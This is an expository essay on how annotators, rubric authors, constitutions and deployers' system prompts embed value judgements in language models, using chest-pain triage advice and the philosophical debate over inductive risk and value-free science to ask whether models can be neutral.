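# Expert judgement in AI training: neutral capability or particular values, and who answers for it

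## How people's judgement enters a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. After its first training, a model tends to reproduce whatever its texts contain, including both good and bad advice, so developers train it further on people's judgements of what a good answer is. Some of these people are annotators, whom developers or their contractors pay to write, compare or grade answers. Others are document authors, who wrote the texts the model learns from or the guidelines that direct its training.

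The question "Should I go to hospital with this chest pain?" can be used to trace how people's judgement enters a language model. Many people now put such questions to a chatbot first. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours.

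The right advice for chest pain depends on the kind of pain. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on written cases that three physicians had first sorted by urgency. According to the study's supplement, the physicians held that new chest pain on exertion calls for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and that a sudden tearing pain spreading to the back calls for the emergency department at once. A patient who types one line has supplied neither description. The model can ask for more detail, reassure the patient, or send them to hospital. The wrong choice may lead to a fatal delay, or to a needless visit that costs money and adds to the queue.

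### The texts a model learns from

People's judgement enters a language model before anyone grades its answers, when developers select the text it will learn from. They collect web text and discard part of it with a quality filter, a program that scores each document and drops those with low scores. Some filters apply simple rules about punctuation, symbols or forbidden words. Others use a classifier, a small model trained on examples to sort texts into two groups. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reconstructs the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3 (2020). That classifier learned to tell Wikipedia, a set of books and a collection of web pages called OpenWebText from a random sample of the web. It then gave a new page a high score if the page resembled the collections people had chosen, without anyone having to judge whether the page was true.

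Such a filter would easily pass an encyclopaedia article on heart attacks, but it might reject a forum post in which a woman describes, in her own dialect, the jaw ache she mistook for toothache. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that classifier filters may remove good text written in dialect, colloquial language or the speech of particular social groups. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that "high-quality" has no settled meaning for training text. No reference collection is likely to include an example of everything that people would call good. Losing one forum post may affect how well the model recognises symptoms in a patient's own words, though it need not change the medical advice, since textbooks describe the same symptoms.

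Other filters remove text that annotators would find toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tests a widely used one, the Perspective API, and notes that its training data "reflects the normative values of its annotators". A developer who uses such a filter also has to choose a cut-off, and the guide tests five.

Some teams check their filters against human judgement. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes the making of an Arabic model, annotators marked sample texts as high or low quality, and the team compared these labels with the output of three classifiers. On one set of texts, two classifiers had high overall accuracy but identified none of the texts that the annotators had marked as high quality. Newer filters still differ in what they select for, and *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026)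 compares several by whether they give weight to grammar, content or the handling of symbols. Outsiders often cannot make such comparisons for commercial models because, according to *AboutMe* (2024), developers' descriptions of their filters are sometimes missing or too vague for others to reproduce the filters.

### Example answers and comparisons

After this first training the model can continue a text about chest pain, but it hasn't been trained to answer a patient. Annotators train it to do this by writing example answers for it to imitate or by rewriting its poor ones. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold profiles Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. When an answer strikes Chiao as "misleading", "alarmist" or "not quite safe", she writes a better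 one. Whether an answer misleads about the signs of a heart attack is largely a medical question, but another emergency doctor could disagree with her about when urging a worried person towards hospital becomes alarmist.

Annotators also compare answers. Suppose one answer tells the chest-pain patient to call an ambulance, and another asks whether the pain spreads or comes with effort and, if it does neither, suggests seeing a doctor tomorrow. The annotator picks the better one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next steps. If several annotators have judged the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts. The developer then uses the verdicts to build a reward model, a second model that learns to score any answer roughly as the annotators would have ranked it. Finally, the developer trains the language model further so that high-scoring answers become more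 likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the annotators' comparisons. With either method, the annotators don't see the messages of patients who later use the model, which applies a pattern it learned from other cases.

The developer chooses the annotators, who may be cardiologists, crowdworkers or a cross-section of the public. It may ask them which answer best fits company policy, or which one they would want to receive. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, distinguish prescriptive guidelines, which define a word like "helpful" and ask annotators to keep to that definition, from descriptive ones, which leave the meaning to each annotator. The developer then checks the work by comparing it with its own reference answers or by measuring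 how far the annotators agree with one another. It must also combine their judgements. If seven annotators in ten prefer one answer, the training data can record either that this answer won or that 70% preferred it, and only the second record shows that some annotators disagreed.

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic made these choices in opposite ways. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they marked down would-be annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A team at Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads OpenAI's annotators as stand-ins for the designers and Anthropic's as independent witnesses. An annotator who would send almost everyone with chest pain to hospital could fail OpenAI's screening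 and pass Anthropic's. Both companies' accounts are four years old, and current practice may differ.

### Rubrics and constitutions

A comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not why. A rubric lists the criteria that a person or program uses to grade an answer. A rubric for the chest-pain question might include criteria for asking about breathlessness, giving the warning signs that call for an ambulance, and avoiding needless alarm.

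*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such lists train a model. Each medical question came with 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (an error to avoid). In one version, the researchers set the weights by hand, with 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall avoided. An AI judge checked which criteria an answer met, and the answer's reward was the share of the total weight it earned. If "mentions the ambulance" is essential and "avoids needless alarm" is optional, training pushes the model towards recommending hospital, and swapping those labels pushes it the other way. In another version, the judge saw the whole list with its labels and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. That version worked better overall, but it left the final weighing of the criteria to the AI judge.

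AI models write some of these lists. Gunjal and colleagues mostly had models derive rubrics from reference answers because human-written rubrics were scarce. Training with human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, compared with 35.9% for AI-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0% for AI-written rubrics without them. The expert's contribution evidently matters even when it reaches the model indirectly, though it is then harder to trace to a person.

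Commercial developers use professionals on a large scale. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), whose data the vendor Surge AI publishes, uses 10 to 40 expert criteria for each task. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company's network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries has reviewed over 700,000 example responses, judging, among other things, whether each was "appropriately cautious". The company turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that the physicians help with training as well as evaluation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says the collaboration shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is very nearly the chest-pain question.

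A constitution, which some developers call a model specification, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave and weigh competing aims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats constitutions and rubrics together, since both put the criteria behind a reward into words. They differ mostly in scope, because each of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics fits one question, while a constitution has to cover questions its writers never thought of. In constitutional AI, a second AI model takes the annotators' place, reading two answers to the chest-pain patient and ranking them by applying a principle.

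A principle might tell the judging model to favour the answer a careful doctor would give. The people who wrote it chose the word "careful" but did not say how many needless hospital visits a careful doctor accepts to catch one heart attack. The judging model fills that gap from patterns in its training texts. Coyne therefore finds two sources of judgement in the method, the designers who pick the principles and the mass of earlier writing that gives the words their meaning. The developer decides who drafts the text, how specific it is and which model applies it. In one variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a body outside the company, chosen for instance to be representative, selects the principles. In another, Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts them from annotators' past choices.

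### The deployer's instructions

The last contribution of judgement comes after training, from the deployer, the organisation that puts a model into a product. The deployer usually gives the model standing instructions that the user does not see, called a system prompt. The test in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a system prompt that defined four levels of urgency and asked for a level, a rationale, a risk summary, a next step and a confidence rating in every reply. A hospital or an insurer could define "emergency" for chest pain in the same way, and whoever wrote the definition would change the threshold without retraining the model.

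Even a short instruction can change how a model responds. Hua and colleagues ran 11 models on medical conversations, once with the patient's words alone and once with an added request to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Ten of the 11 chose the right kind of action more reliably with the request. Scores, averaged over the four kinds of action, ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 without it and from 46.9 to 63.4 with it. The prompted models still tended to recommend care too early. When the right step was to ask for more information, as it is for a one-line message about chest pain, they did so in only 33.5% of their answers. The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the result doesn't show what deployers actually ask for. Users of ChatGPT Health can also add custom instructions that change how it frames its answers.

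### The claim and the opposing view

The criticism of this arrangement rests on four premises.

1. The people whose judgements shape the model are few, and they do not represent those who use it.
2. Their judgements contain values on which reasonable people differ.
3. The deployed model carries those values.
4. Developers present the result as neutral, or users receive it as neutral.

The conclusion is that someone must answer for the values by explaining and justifying them to the people they affect. The full argument needs all four premises, and each can fail separately. For example, a few pharmacologists can settle a drug dose without wronging anybody. Values that do not survive training need no defence. A company that openly declares its own view deceives nobody, though it may still owe its users reasons for that view.

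The chest-pain case gives the premises some initial support, though more for some than for others. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, which is nearly 900,000 for each of the roughly 260 physicians. That is a small group, but it can still be competent. "Appropriately cautious" clearly calls for a value judgement, since someone has to decide how much caution is appropriate. The evidence on neutrality is mixed. OpenAI describes its health model as evaluated "against clinical standards" and the outcome as "support that people can trust", but the same announcement credits the physicians and warns that the service is not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI does not state there how many false alarms it accepts to avoid a missed emergency.

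The opposing view is that models learn skill from experts. On this view, a cardiologist who corrects an answer about chest pain teaches the model which symptoms point to a blocked artery, much as she would teach a student, without passing on her politics. There is reasonable evidence for this. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on rubrics also raised scores on a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms over training on an AI judge's overall ratings, and the test's answer key does not depend on a rubric author's tastes. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* likewise reports gains on tests that independent teams had designed. OpenAI had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated its GPT-5.5 Instant model's answers higher. A model that only copied its teachers' habits would be unlikely to surpass them. But OpenAI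 ran this evaluation itself, and physicians' ratings would not reveal a leaning that the whole profession shares.

Some apparent values may also be mistakes. In January 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. These errors seem to reflect trouble with particular cases rather than a reckless attitude to risk, because all 64 responses came from two scenarios, asthma and a complication of diabetes. A further test on four textbook emergencies, including the tearing chest pain, produced no such error in 128 responses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that a later model, ChatGPT-5.5, under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases. The cases differ too much for a direct comparison, but failures of this kind look like gaps in skill,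 which better training can close.

Expertise settles fewer questions in some fields than in others. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon* to write rubrics for jokes, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company would need experts who know how humour varies from place to place. Medicine also has questions with more than one acceptable answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues included cases in which their physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department. Medical knowledge alone does not settle which to recommend, but the model had to name a single level, and it named the less urgent one 72.7% of the time. The study's results cannot show whether that lean came from the physicians' sense of caution, the weights in a rubric or something nobody intended, so defenders of the skill view still have to explain why it is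 not a value, and critics still have to show whose value it is.

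## Facts and values in an expert's judgement

A doctor who advises a patient with chest pain does three things. She forms a belief about the facts, such as how likely the pain is to come from the heart and what a delay would do in that case. She reaches that belief through skill, which includes knowing what to ask, noticing an odd answer and reading a heart tracing correctly. And she weighs the outcomes, because a needless night in an emergency department and an untreated heart attack are not equally bad. The patient hears only "go to hospital" and can't separate the belief, the skill and the weighing from those words alone.

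Beliefs, skill and caution affect an expert's mistakes in different ways. Evidence can correct a false belief. Poor skill leads to more missed heart attacks and more false alarms, and better training can reduce both together. But a doctor who becomes more cautious without becoming more skilled misses fewer heart attacks only by sending more healthy people to hospital. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes the same trade-off in laboratory work, where a scientist who makes a given test stricter gets fewer false positives but more false negatives, and needs a more accurate test to reduce both.

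This gives a rough way to tell what a model has picked up from its experts. If training lowers both kinds of error, the model has gained skill. If it lowers one and raises the other, the model has probably become more or less cautious. The same round of training can change both skill and caution, so the check works best when a developer publishes the two error rates separately.

### Two doctors and one probability

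Suppose two doctors see the same patient and agree that the chance of a serious condition is 3%. They also agree on what the hospital can do and what a delay would mean. Each of them compares expected costs, that is, how bad a mistake would be multiplied by the chance of making it. Let p be the chance that the condition is serious, C(miss) the badness of keeping a seriously ill patient at home, and C(false alarm) the badness of sending a well one to hospital. Right decisions cost nothing. Advising hospital is a mistake only if the patient is well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Advising the patient to stay at home is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C(miss). Hospital is the better advice when

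p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

The right-hand side is a threshold, and it contains no medical facts about this patient. One doctor thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%, and since the patient's probability of 3% is below it, she tells the patient to stay at home. Her colleague thinks a miss is 99 times as bad. His threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so he tells the patient to go. At a probability of 3%, the advice changes when a miss is judged about 32 times as bad as a false alarm (97 divided by 3).

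Among 1,000 such patients, about 30 have the serious condition. The cautious doctor sends all 1,000 to hospital, about 970 of them needlessly, while the other doctor leaves about 30 seriously ill people at home. The doctors give opposite advice even though they agree on all the facts. A further test might end the disagreement by moving the probability well below 1% or well above 5%.

The example is simpler than real practice. Doctors seldom put a number on how much worse a miss is, and some send patients to hospital for fear of a lawsuit. Two doctors with the same values can also give opposite advice. If both use the 5% threshold, they will disagree when one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 6%. The disagreement that researchers measure among doctors can come from different values or different estimates.

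### The argument from inductive risk

The two doctors differ over what to advise. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made a more ambitious claim, that values enter even before anyone gives advice, when a scientist accepts a hypothesis as true. His argument has four steps and a conclusion:

1. A scientist's work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
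3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements in doing science.

Rudner illustrated the fourth step with two factory tests. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. His argument applies even to a perfect scientist, since she still has to decide when she has enough evidence. Rudner thought the usual arguments on his own side were weak. One was that scientists choose their problems according to their interests, but an opponent could answer that this choice comes before the science starts. Another was that scientists have biases, to which the opponent could reply that a perfect scientist would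 keep hers out of the work.

According to Douglas, the philosopher Carl Hempel first used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, Brown and Stegenga examine Havstad's 2022 reconstruction of the argument and conclude that it is valid with one small repair. They leave open whether its premises are true, and most of the dispute has been about the premises.

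Douglas found the same risk in choices that scientists make long before they accept a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years. Pathologists have classified its slides of female rats' livers at least three times, with different results. In the 1990 round, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled the labels by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after that count. If pathologists count every borderline growth as harmless, they will miss some cancers, and regulators who rely on the count will set limits that are too lax. Counting them all as cancer will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for needless rules.

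The pathologists' task was close to an annotator's. Each had to put items into categories, some items were borderline, and recording only the majority's label hid the doubt. Scientists often conceal which group a sample comes from to prevent bias towards a convenient result. Concealment failed with the dioxin slides because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. It can't work at all for an annotator comparing medical answers, who has to read the advice to grade it.

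Douglas limits how values may enter an expert's judgement. In her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she separates a direct role for values from an indirect one. According to a discussion of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, values in their direct role are reasons for a decision, while in their indirect role they help a scientist manage uncertainty about the evidence. Douglas allows only the indirect role when a scientist is choosing between hypotheses. A doctor's dislike of crowded emergency departments is no reason to think that a patient is well, but the harm that crowding does can affect how much doubt she should tolerate before sending someone home. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas points out that institutions already set different standards for this reason. Emergency departments accept many false alarms so that they miss few heart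 attacks, and courts let some guilty people go so that they convict few innocent ones.

### Can the expert just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first step of Rudner's argument. He held that scientists should say how probable hypotheses are instead of accepting or rejecting them. Suppose tests give a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability could be high enough for a vet who inoculates pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who inoculates children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If she reports the probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

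On this view, both doctors in the chest-pain example should say "3%" and let the patient decide. This is appealing because the patient knows things about her life that the doctors don't. Someone who lives alone, two hours from a hospital, could reasonably choose differently from someone who lives next door to one.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 3% accepts the hypothesis that it is 3%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that figure is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's objection was among the weightiest his own view faced, and that the view's difficulties might be fatal, though he thought they would not save Rudner's view. He also conceded that his account looks little like science as people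 know it, since textbooks print the laws of electrodynamics without attaching a probability to them.

Douglas later repeated Rudner's objection and wrote that, to her knowledge, his critics had not addressed it. Jeffrey had answered it, but only in a few lines, and his answer doesn't remove the difficulty in practice. A doctor's 3% depends on earlier decisions, such as which studies to trust and whether "tightness" counts as chest pain. If the evidence really supports anything from 1% to 6%, choosing to say "3%" can affect whether the risk passes either doctor's threshold, since both thresholds lie within that range.

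Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that an expert can avoid this problem because she doesn't need to give a single probability. She can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or make her result conditional on an assumption. If doubt remains, she can weaken the statement until it is as certain as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". Betz thinks she can assert such statements without a value judgement, because no decision-maker worries about the remaining chance that they are false. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It describes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

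Betz's motive is close to that of critics who say language models pass on a few experts' values. He wants democratic institutions, rather than "a handful of experts", to set a society's goals, and he thinks people lose some autonomy in private life if the findings they rely on have moral assumptions built in. But he believes careful wording can address these concerns.

Douglas anticipated Betz's argument in a passage of her 2009 book that he quotes. She argues that even a statement of uncertainty can be inaccurate, and that calling it accurate enough means judging that no important harm would follow from the error. Betz seems right that this does not hold for every statement. "We do not know what is causing your pain" can be true beyond any doubt that matters. But it gives the patient very little help, and an expert who hedges more leaves more of the decision to someone who knows less. *The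 example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that the panel does not avoid the need to "translate" claims. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, by Steele, also defends Rudner's conclusion, partly on the basis of the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Betz grants that scientists may be unable to identify every uncertainty, and treats freedom from values as an ideal to approach.

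Rudner's view may also make it harder to reject bad research practices. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who lets moral or political values help to justify hypotheses must also accept some of the questionable research practices that have made so many published findings hard to repeat. Douglas's limit on the direct role of values is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on scientists being able to keep to it. An outsider who sees a borderline slide marked "harmless" can't tell whether the pathologist was dealing with uncertainty or pleasing a client.

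The two sides disagree little about advice, which is the most important point for language models. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, defines the value-free ideal as a rule for "genuinely scientific choices", and Betz's version concerns the justification of scientific findings. If Jeffrey and Betz are right, a doctor can say "3%" without making a value judgement, but they neither show nor claim that she can add "so stay at home" without making one. Jeffrey's rule for rational choice multiplies probabilities by utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad the outcomes are, and the threshold in the chest-pain example follows from that rule.

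### When the annotator has to pick one answer

An annotator who compares two answers to the chest-pain patient often cannot report a probability. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discuss inductive risk in this kind of training, arguing that moral and political values unavoidably enter many decisions to accept or reject a claim. Their argument is stronger for the annotator than for the scientist in Rudner's laboratory, because the annotator is choosing between pieces of advice, and even defenders of value-free science would agree that such values enter that choice.

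The choice also combines belief and value, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Suppose one annotator puts the chance of a serious condition at 3% and would recommend hospital for any chance above 1%, while another puts it at 6% and has a threshold of 5%. Both prefer the answer that recommends hospital, so the training data record the same preference twice. If better research then puts the true chance at 2%, the first annotator should keep her verdict and the second should reverse his, but nobody can tell from the data which annotator is which. A reward model trained on these choices learns to favour sending such patients to hospital, with no record of how much of the preference came from belief and how much from caution.

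A record that 70% of annotators preferred an answer measures how they chose, not how likely the patient is to be ill, which is the probability Jeffrey asked for. The two can look alike, but ten cautious doctors might all send a patient to hospital even though each put the risk of illness at 3%.

The replies to Rudner do help if one of the two answers follows their advice. Such an answer might say that about 3 in 100 people with these symptoms have a serious condition, describe what the hospital could do, and leave the decision to the patient. But preferring that answer is also partly a value judgement, because it puts the patient's freedom to decide above the protection that firmer advice would give to people who misjudge a small risk or are too frightened to think about percentages. Annotators also may not choose such answers often. González Barman and colleagues warn that evaluators might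 prefer concise, simple answers to scientific questions even when the simplification misleads.

Developers could separate more of the facts from the values in an annotator's judgement by asking for each separately. An annotator could first estimate the chance of a serious condition, then choose the better advice. With enough cases of differing risk, a developer could estimate the threshold at which each annotator's advice changes. A rubric can make a similar division, with one criterion for stating the risk correctly and another for recommending the right action. Researchers could check the first criterion against patient records. For the second, someone would still have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, but they would at least have to write that decision down. A deployed model would then have to either apply one threshold to everyone or let users set their own.

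### Words that describe and judge at once

Values can also enter through the words in an annotator's instructions. As Betz notes, the philosopher Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concept" in 1985 for a concept that both describes and evaluates something. Calling an act "cruel", for example, roughly describes it and also condemns it. "Harmful", "professional" and "healthy" are similar, though the judgement in them is often less obvious. Hilary Putnam and John Dupré have argued that such concepts make it impossible to fully separate factual statements from evaluative ones. Betz, whose defence of value-free science concerns uncertainty, says it does not answer this argument.

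One way to test the argument is to replace the word with a plain description and see whether anything is missing. If "harmful" becomes "damages the body", a surgeon's cut is harmful and humiliating a patient is not. Adding "without a greater benefit" excludes the surgeon's cut, but then the annotator has to weigh benefits against damage, which is the judgement the description was meant to remove.

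Calling a reply "professional" can involve a value judgement, even though some features of professional writing are easy to check. A rubric could define a professional reply to a patient as one with correct spelling, no slang and no details about other patients. An annotator could check all of that without sharing the rubric author's outlook. But if a doctor writes to a frightened teenager in the teenager's own slang, one colleague may think her unprofessional and another may think her good at her job. Although they agree about what she wrote, they disagree about what a doctor owes a patient, and checking the listed features can't resolve that disagreement.

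Much of what "healthy" describes can be measured, such as blood pressure. Two doctors can read the same figure from the same machine, but they need a cut-off to call it healthy. Setting that cut-off requires weighing the harm of leaving people untreated against the harm of treating people who would have been fine. People can also disagree about whether a condition is unhealthy at all. Some deaf people, for example, do not regard their deafness as a loss of health, and a more precise hearing test would not change their minds.

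The descriptive part can therefore be separated for a particular purpose, though not once and for all. If a guideline defines "harmful" as "gives a dose high enough to damage the liver", annotators with very different values can apply it and agree. Betz's advice about conditional statements fits this case, because "on this definition, the answer is harmful" does not commit the annotator to any value. The document author made the value judgement by choosing the definition. But when the definition does not settle a case that the author did not foresee, the annotator has to ask what the rule was for, which is again a question about what is bad and for whom. And when the model refuses a user's request as "harmful", the user normally sees the word, which ordinarily implies blame, and not the definition.

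Whole hypotheses can also combine facts and values. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who writes about the science of well-being, calls such hypotheses mixed claims. They state a causal or statistical relation that researchers can test, but the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Take, for example, the claim "Patients recover better if they leave hospital early". Suppose that patients who leave early are happier with their care but less able to climb stairs six weeks later. The claim is true if recovering better means being satisfied with care, and false if it means getting around without help.

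Better evidence reduces inductive risk, because a scientist who is nearly certain has little reason to think about the consequences of being wrong, but it does not settle the value question in a mixed claim, such as what recovery consists of. A researcher can avoid that question by reporting only "higher satisfaction scores" and "less able to climb stairs", which are purely factual. But a patient who asks a chatbot whether to leave hospital early wants to know whether she will be better off, and the answer has to rely on somebody's idea of being better off. Alexandrova asks researchers to state the values in mixed claims openly and discuss them with the people concerned, rather than give up such claims.

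### Where the weighing makes no difference

Not every expert judgement carries a value that matters. Douglas names two situations in which a scientist has little or no need to weigh the consequences of a mistake. In one, the scientist has almost no chance of being wrong, so the consequences hardly matter, just as people reasonably ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite. In the other, a mistake would affect nothing outside the research itself, as might be true of work on the coherence of atom beams.

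In the chest-pain formula, a doctor's values can be present without affecting the advice. If every reasonable doctor's threshold for advising hospital lies between 1% and 5%, they will all advise it when the chance of a serious condition is 60%, and none will at 0.1%. Their different degrees of caution can change the advice only for patients whose risk falls within that range. The range may contain many patients or few, and people can disagree about which thresholds are reasonable.

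Which dose of a drug is lethal is usually a question of this sort. If one answer gives the figure that toxicologists have established and another is wrong by a factor of ten, an annotator can pick the right one without consulting her values, and a pharmacologist with the opposite politics would pick it too. Deciding which dose is "safe" can be much harder. Douglas reports that countries whose regulators assumed that dioxin has a harmless level set limits about 100 times as high as those in countries whose regulators did not, including the United States. The rat study could not show whether such a level exists, because a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% rise in cancer.

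Experts' values affect their judgement least when they check mathematical proofs. Each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, and a computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. When an annotator marks a proof as invalid because its fourth line divides by zero, she passes on knowledge and skill. Her own preferences matter more when she chooses between two valid proofs, one short and the other easier for a beginner to follow. Similarly, toxicologists can agree on the lethal dose of a common painkiller and still disagree about whether a chatbot should give it to a stranger who hasn't said why he is asking.

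## What it would mean for a model to be neutral

Advice about chest pain includes a value judgement, so a model can't be neutral by making no value judgements. It would have to avoid taking sides between people who would judge differently. Political philosophers have discussed the same problem for governments, which act on behalf of citizens who disagree about how to live, and they distinguish three senses of neutrality.

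A government is neutral in aim if it doesn't act to promote one view of the good life over another. It is neutral in justification if its reasons don't depend on one view being better than the rest. It is neutral in effect if its actions don't make any of these views harder to live by. A law that sends all children to school can be neutral in aim and justification, because children of every background need to read. But it isn't neutral in effect, because it burdens religious communities that would rather teach their children at home. The philosopher John Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for a similar reason. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar definition of neutrality in aim from Rawls and applies it to AI developers as well as states.

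Suppose a patient types one line about chest pain and the model replies, "This could be a heart attack. Go to the emergency department now." The reply is neutral in aim if the developer wanted to catch heart attacks and did not want to make people more cautious than they would choose to be. Outsiders can seldom check what the developer wanted. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent. Annotators, rubric authors and a deployer may also have shaped the reply with different aims.

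The developer can justify the reply on the grounds that almost nobody wants to die of a treatable heart attack. But that doesn't settle whether to use the cautious doctor's 1% threshold or her colleague's 5%, and people with different lives will choose differently. The developer could ask a cross-section of patients where they would set the threshold. Justifying the choice by their answers doesn't require one group to be right about caution, though it assumes that every patient's view should count equally.

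The reply is not neutral in effect. It suits an insured person who dreads illness and lives next door to a hospital. It is much worse for someone who has to pay for the ambulance, or who would rather accept a 3% risk than spend the night on a ward. No reply would serve both people equally well, since a milder one that suited the second would fail the first. At best a model can come closer to neutrality of effect. This fits the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark, quoted by Fisher and colleagues, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

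A developer can therefore be right that its model is neutral in aim even if the model's advice is not neutral in effect. A government that requires models to be neutral, or a developer that tests its own model for political bias, has to specify which kind of neutrality it means.

### The case that judgement is a capability

Besides saying that experts teach models mostly facts, defenders of the skill view can say that a model has no values at all, whatever it has learned. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends a general version of this claim, the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that technological objects do not contain values. In his view, people have values and act on them when they make and use things. A knife can be used to cut bread or to kill someone, and examining the knife won't reveal which its owner prefers.

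In the best-known opposing example, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built low to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. Historians have since disputed the story. Pitt answers that height is a property of the bridge, but any racial policy was Moses's. Boaz Miller replies that an object's physical properties can keep enforcing a value long after its designers are gone. Michael Klenk locates the value in what an object makes people more likely to do. On both accounts, a low bridge can embody a value that no living person intends.

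Even if Pitt is right that a model has no values, the caution in its advice reflects the values of people, such as the annotators who preferred cautious answers or the developer who trained the model on their choices. Those people are still answerable for their values, so the dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. Unlike a knife, a model also makes recommendations. The patient is asking it what to do, whereas someone who picks up a knife has already decided what to cut.

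A better argument for the skill view distinguishes being able to predict a judgement from being disposed to make it. An experienced nurse may know that one consultant would admit a patient and another would send him home, without sharing either consultant's outlook. A model that has learned from both consultants' writing might be able to produce either one's advice. If training gave it only that ability, it would have learned about doctors without acquiring an encoded judgement, meaning a disposition to answer as certain people would.

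If the model applies a 1% or a 5% threshold depending on which one the user asks for, it would seem to favour neither, just as a translator who works into both French and German favours neither language.

### Some answer has to come first

Someone still has to tell the model which threshold to use. A patient who types one line about chest pain hasn't specified one, and at a risk of 3% the two thresholds lead to opposite advice. Whatever the model does without further instruction is its default. It could ask her how she feels about risk, but that is also a default, which gives her more say but delays help if she is having a heart attack.

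The distinction between what a model can predict and what it is disposed to say therefore doesn't help with this patient. The model may be able to write both consultants' advice, but she receives only one. Training on comparisons and rubrics affects that choice by changing which answer comes first, even if the model can still produce the others.

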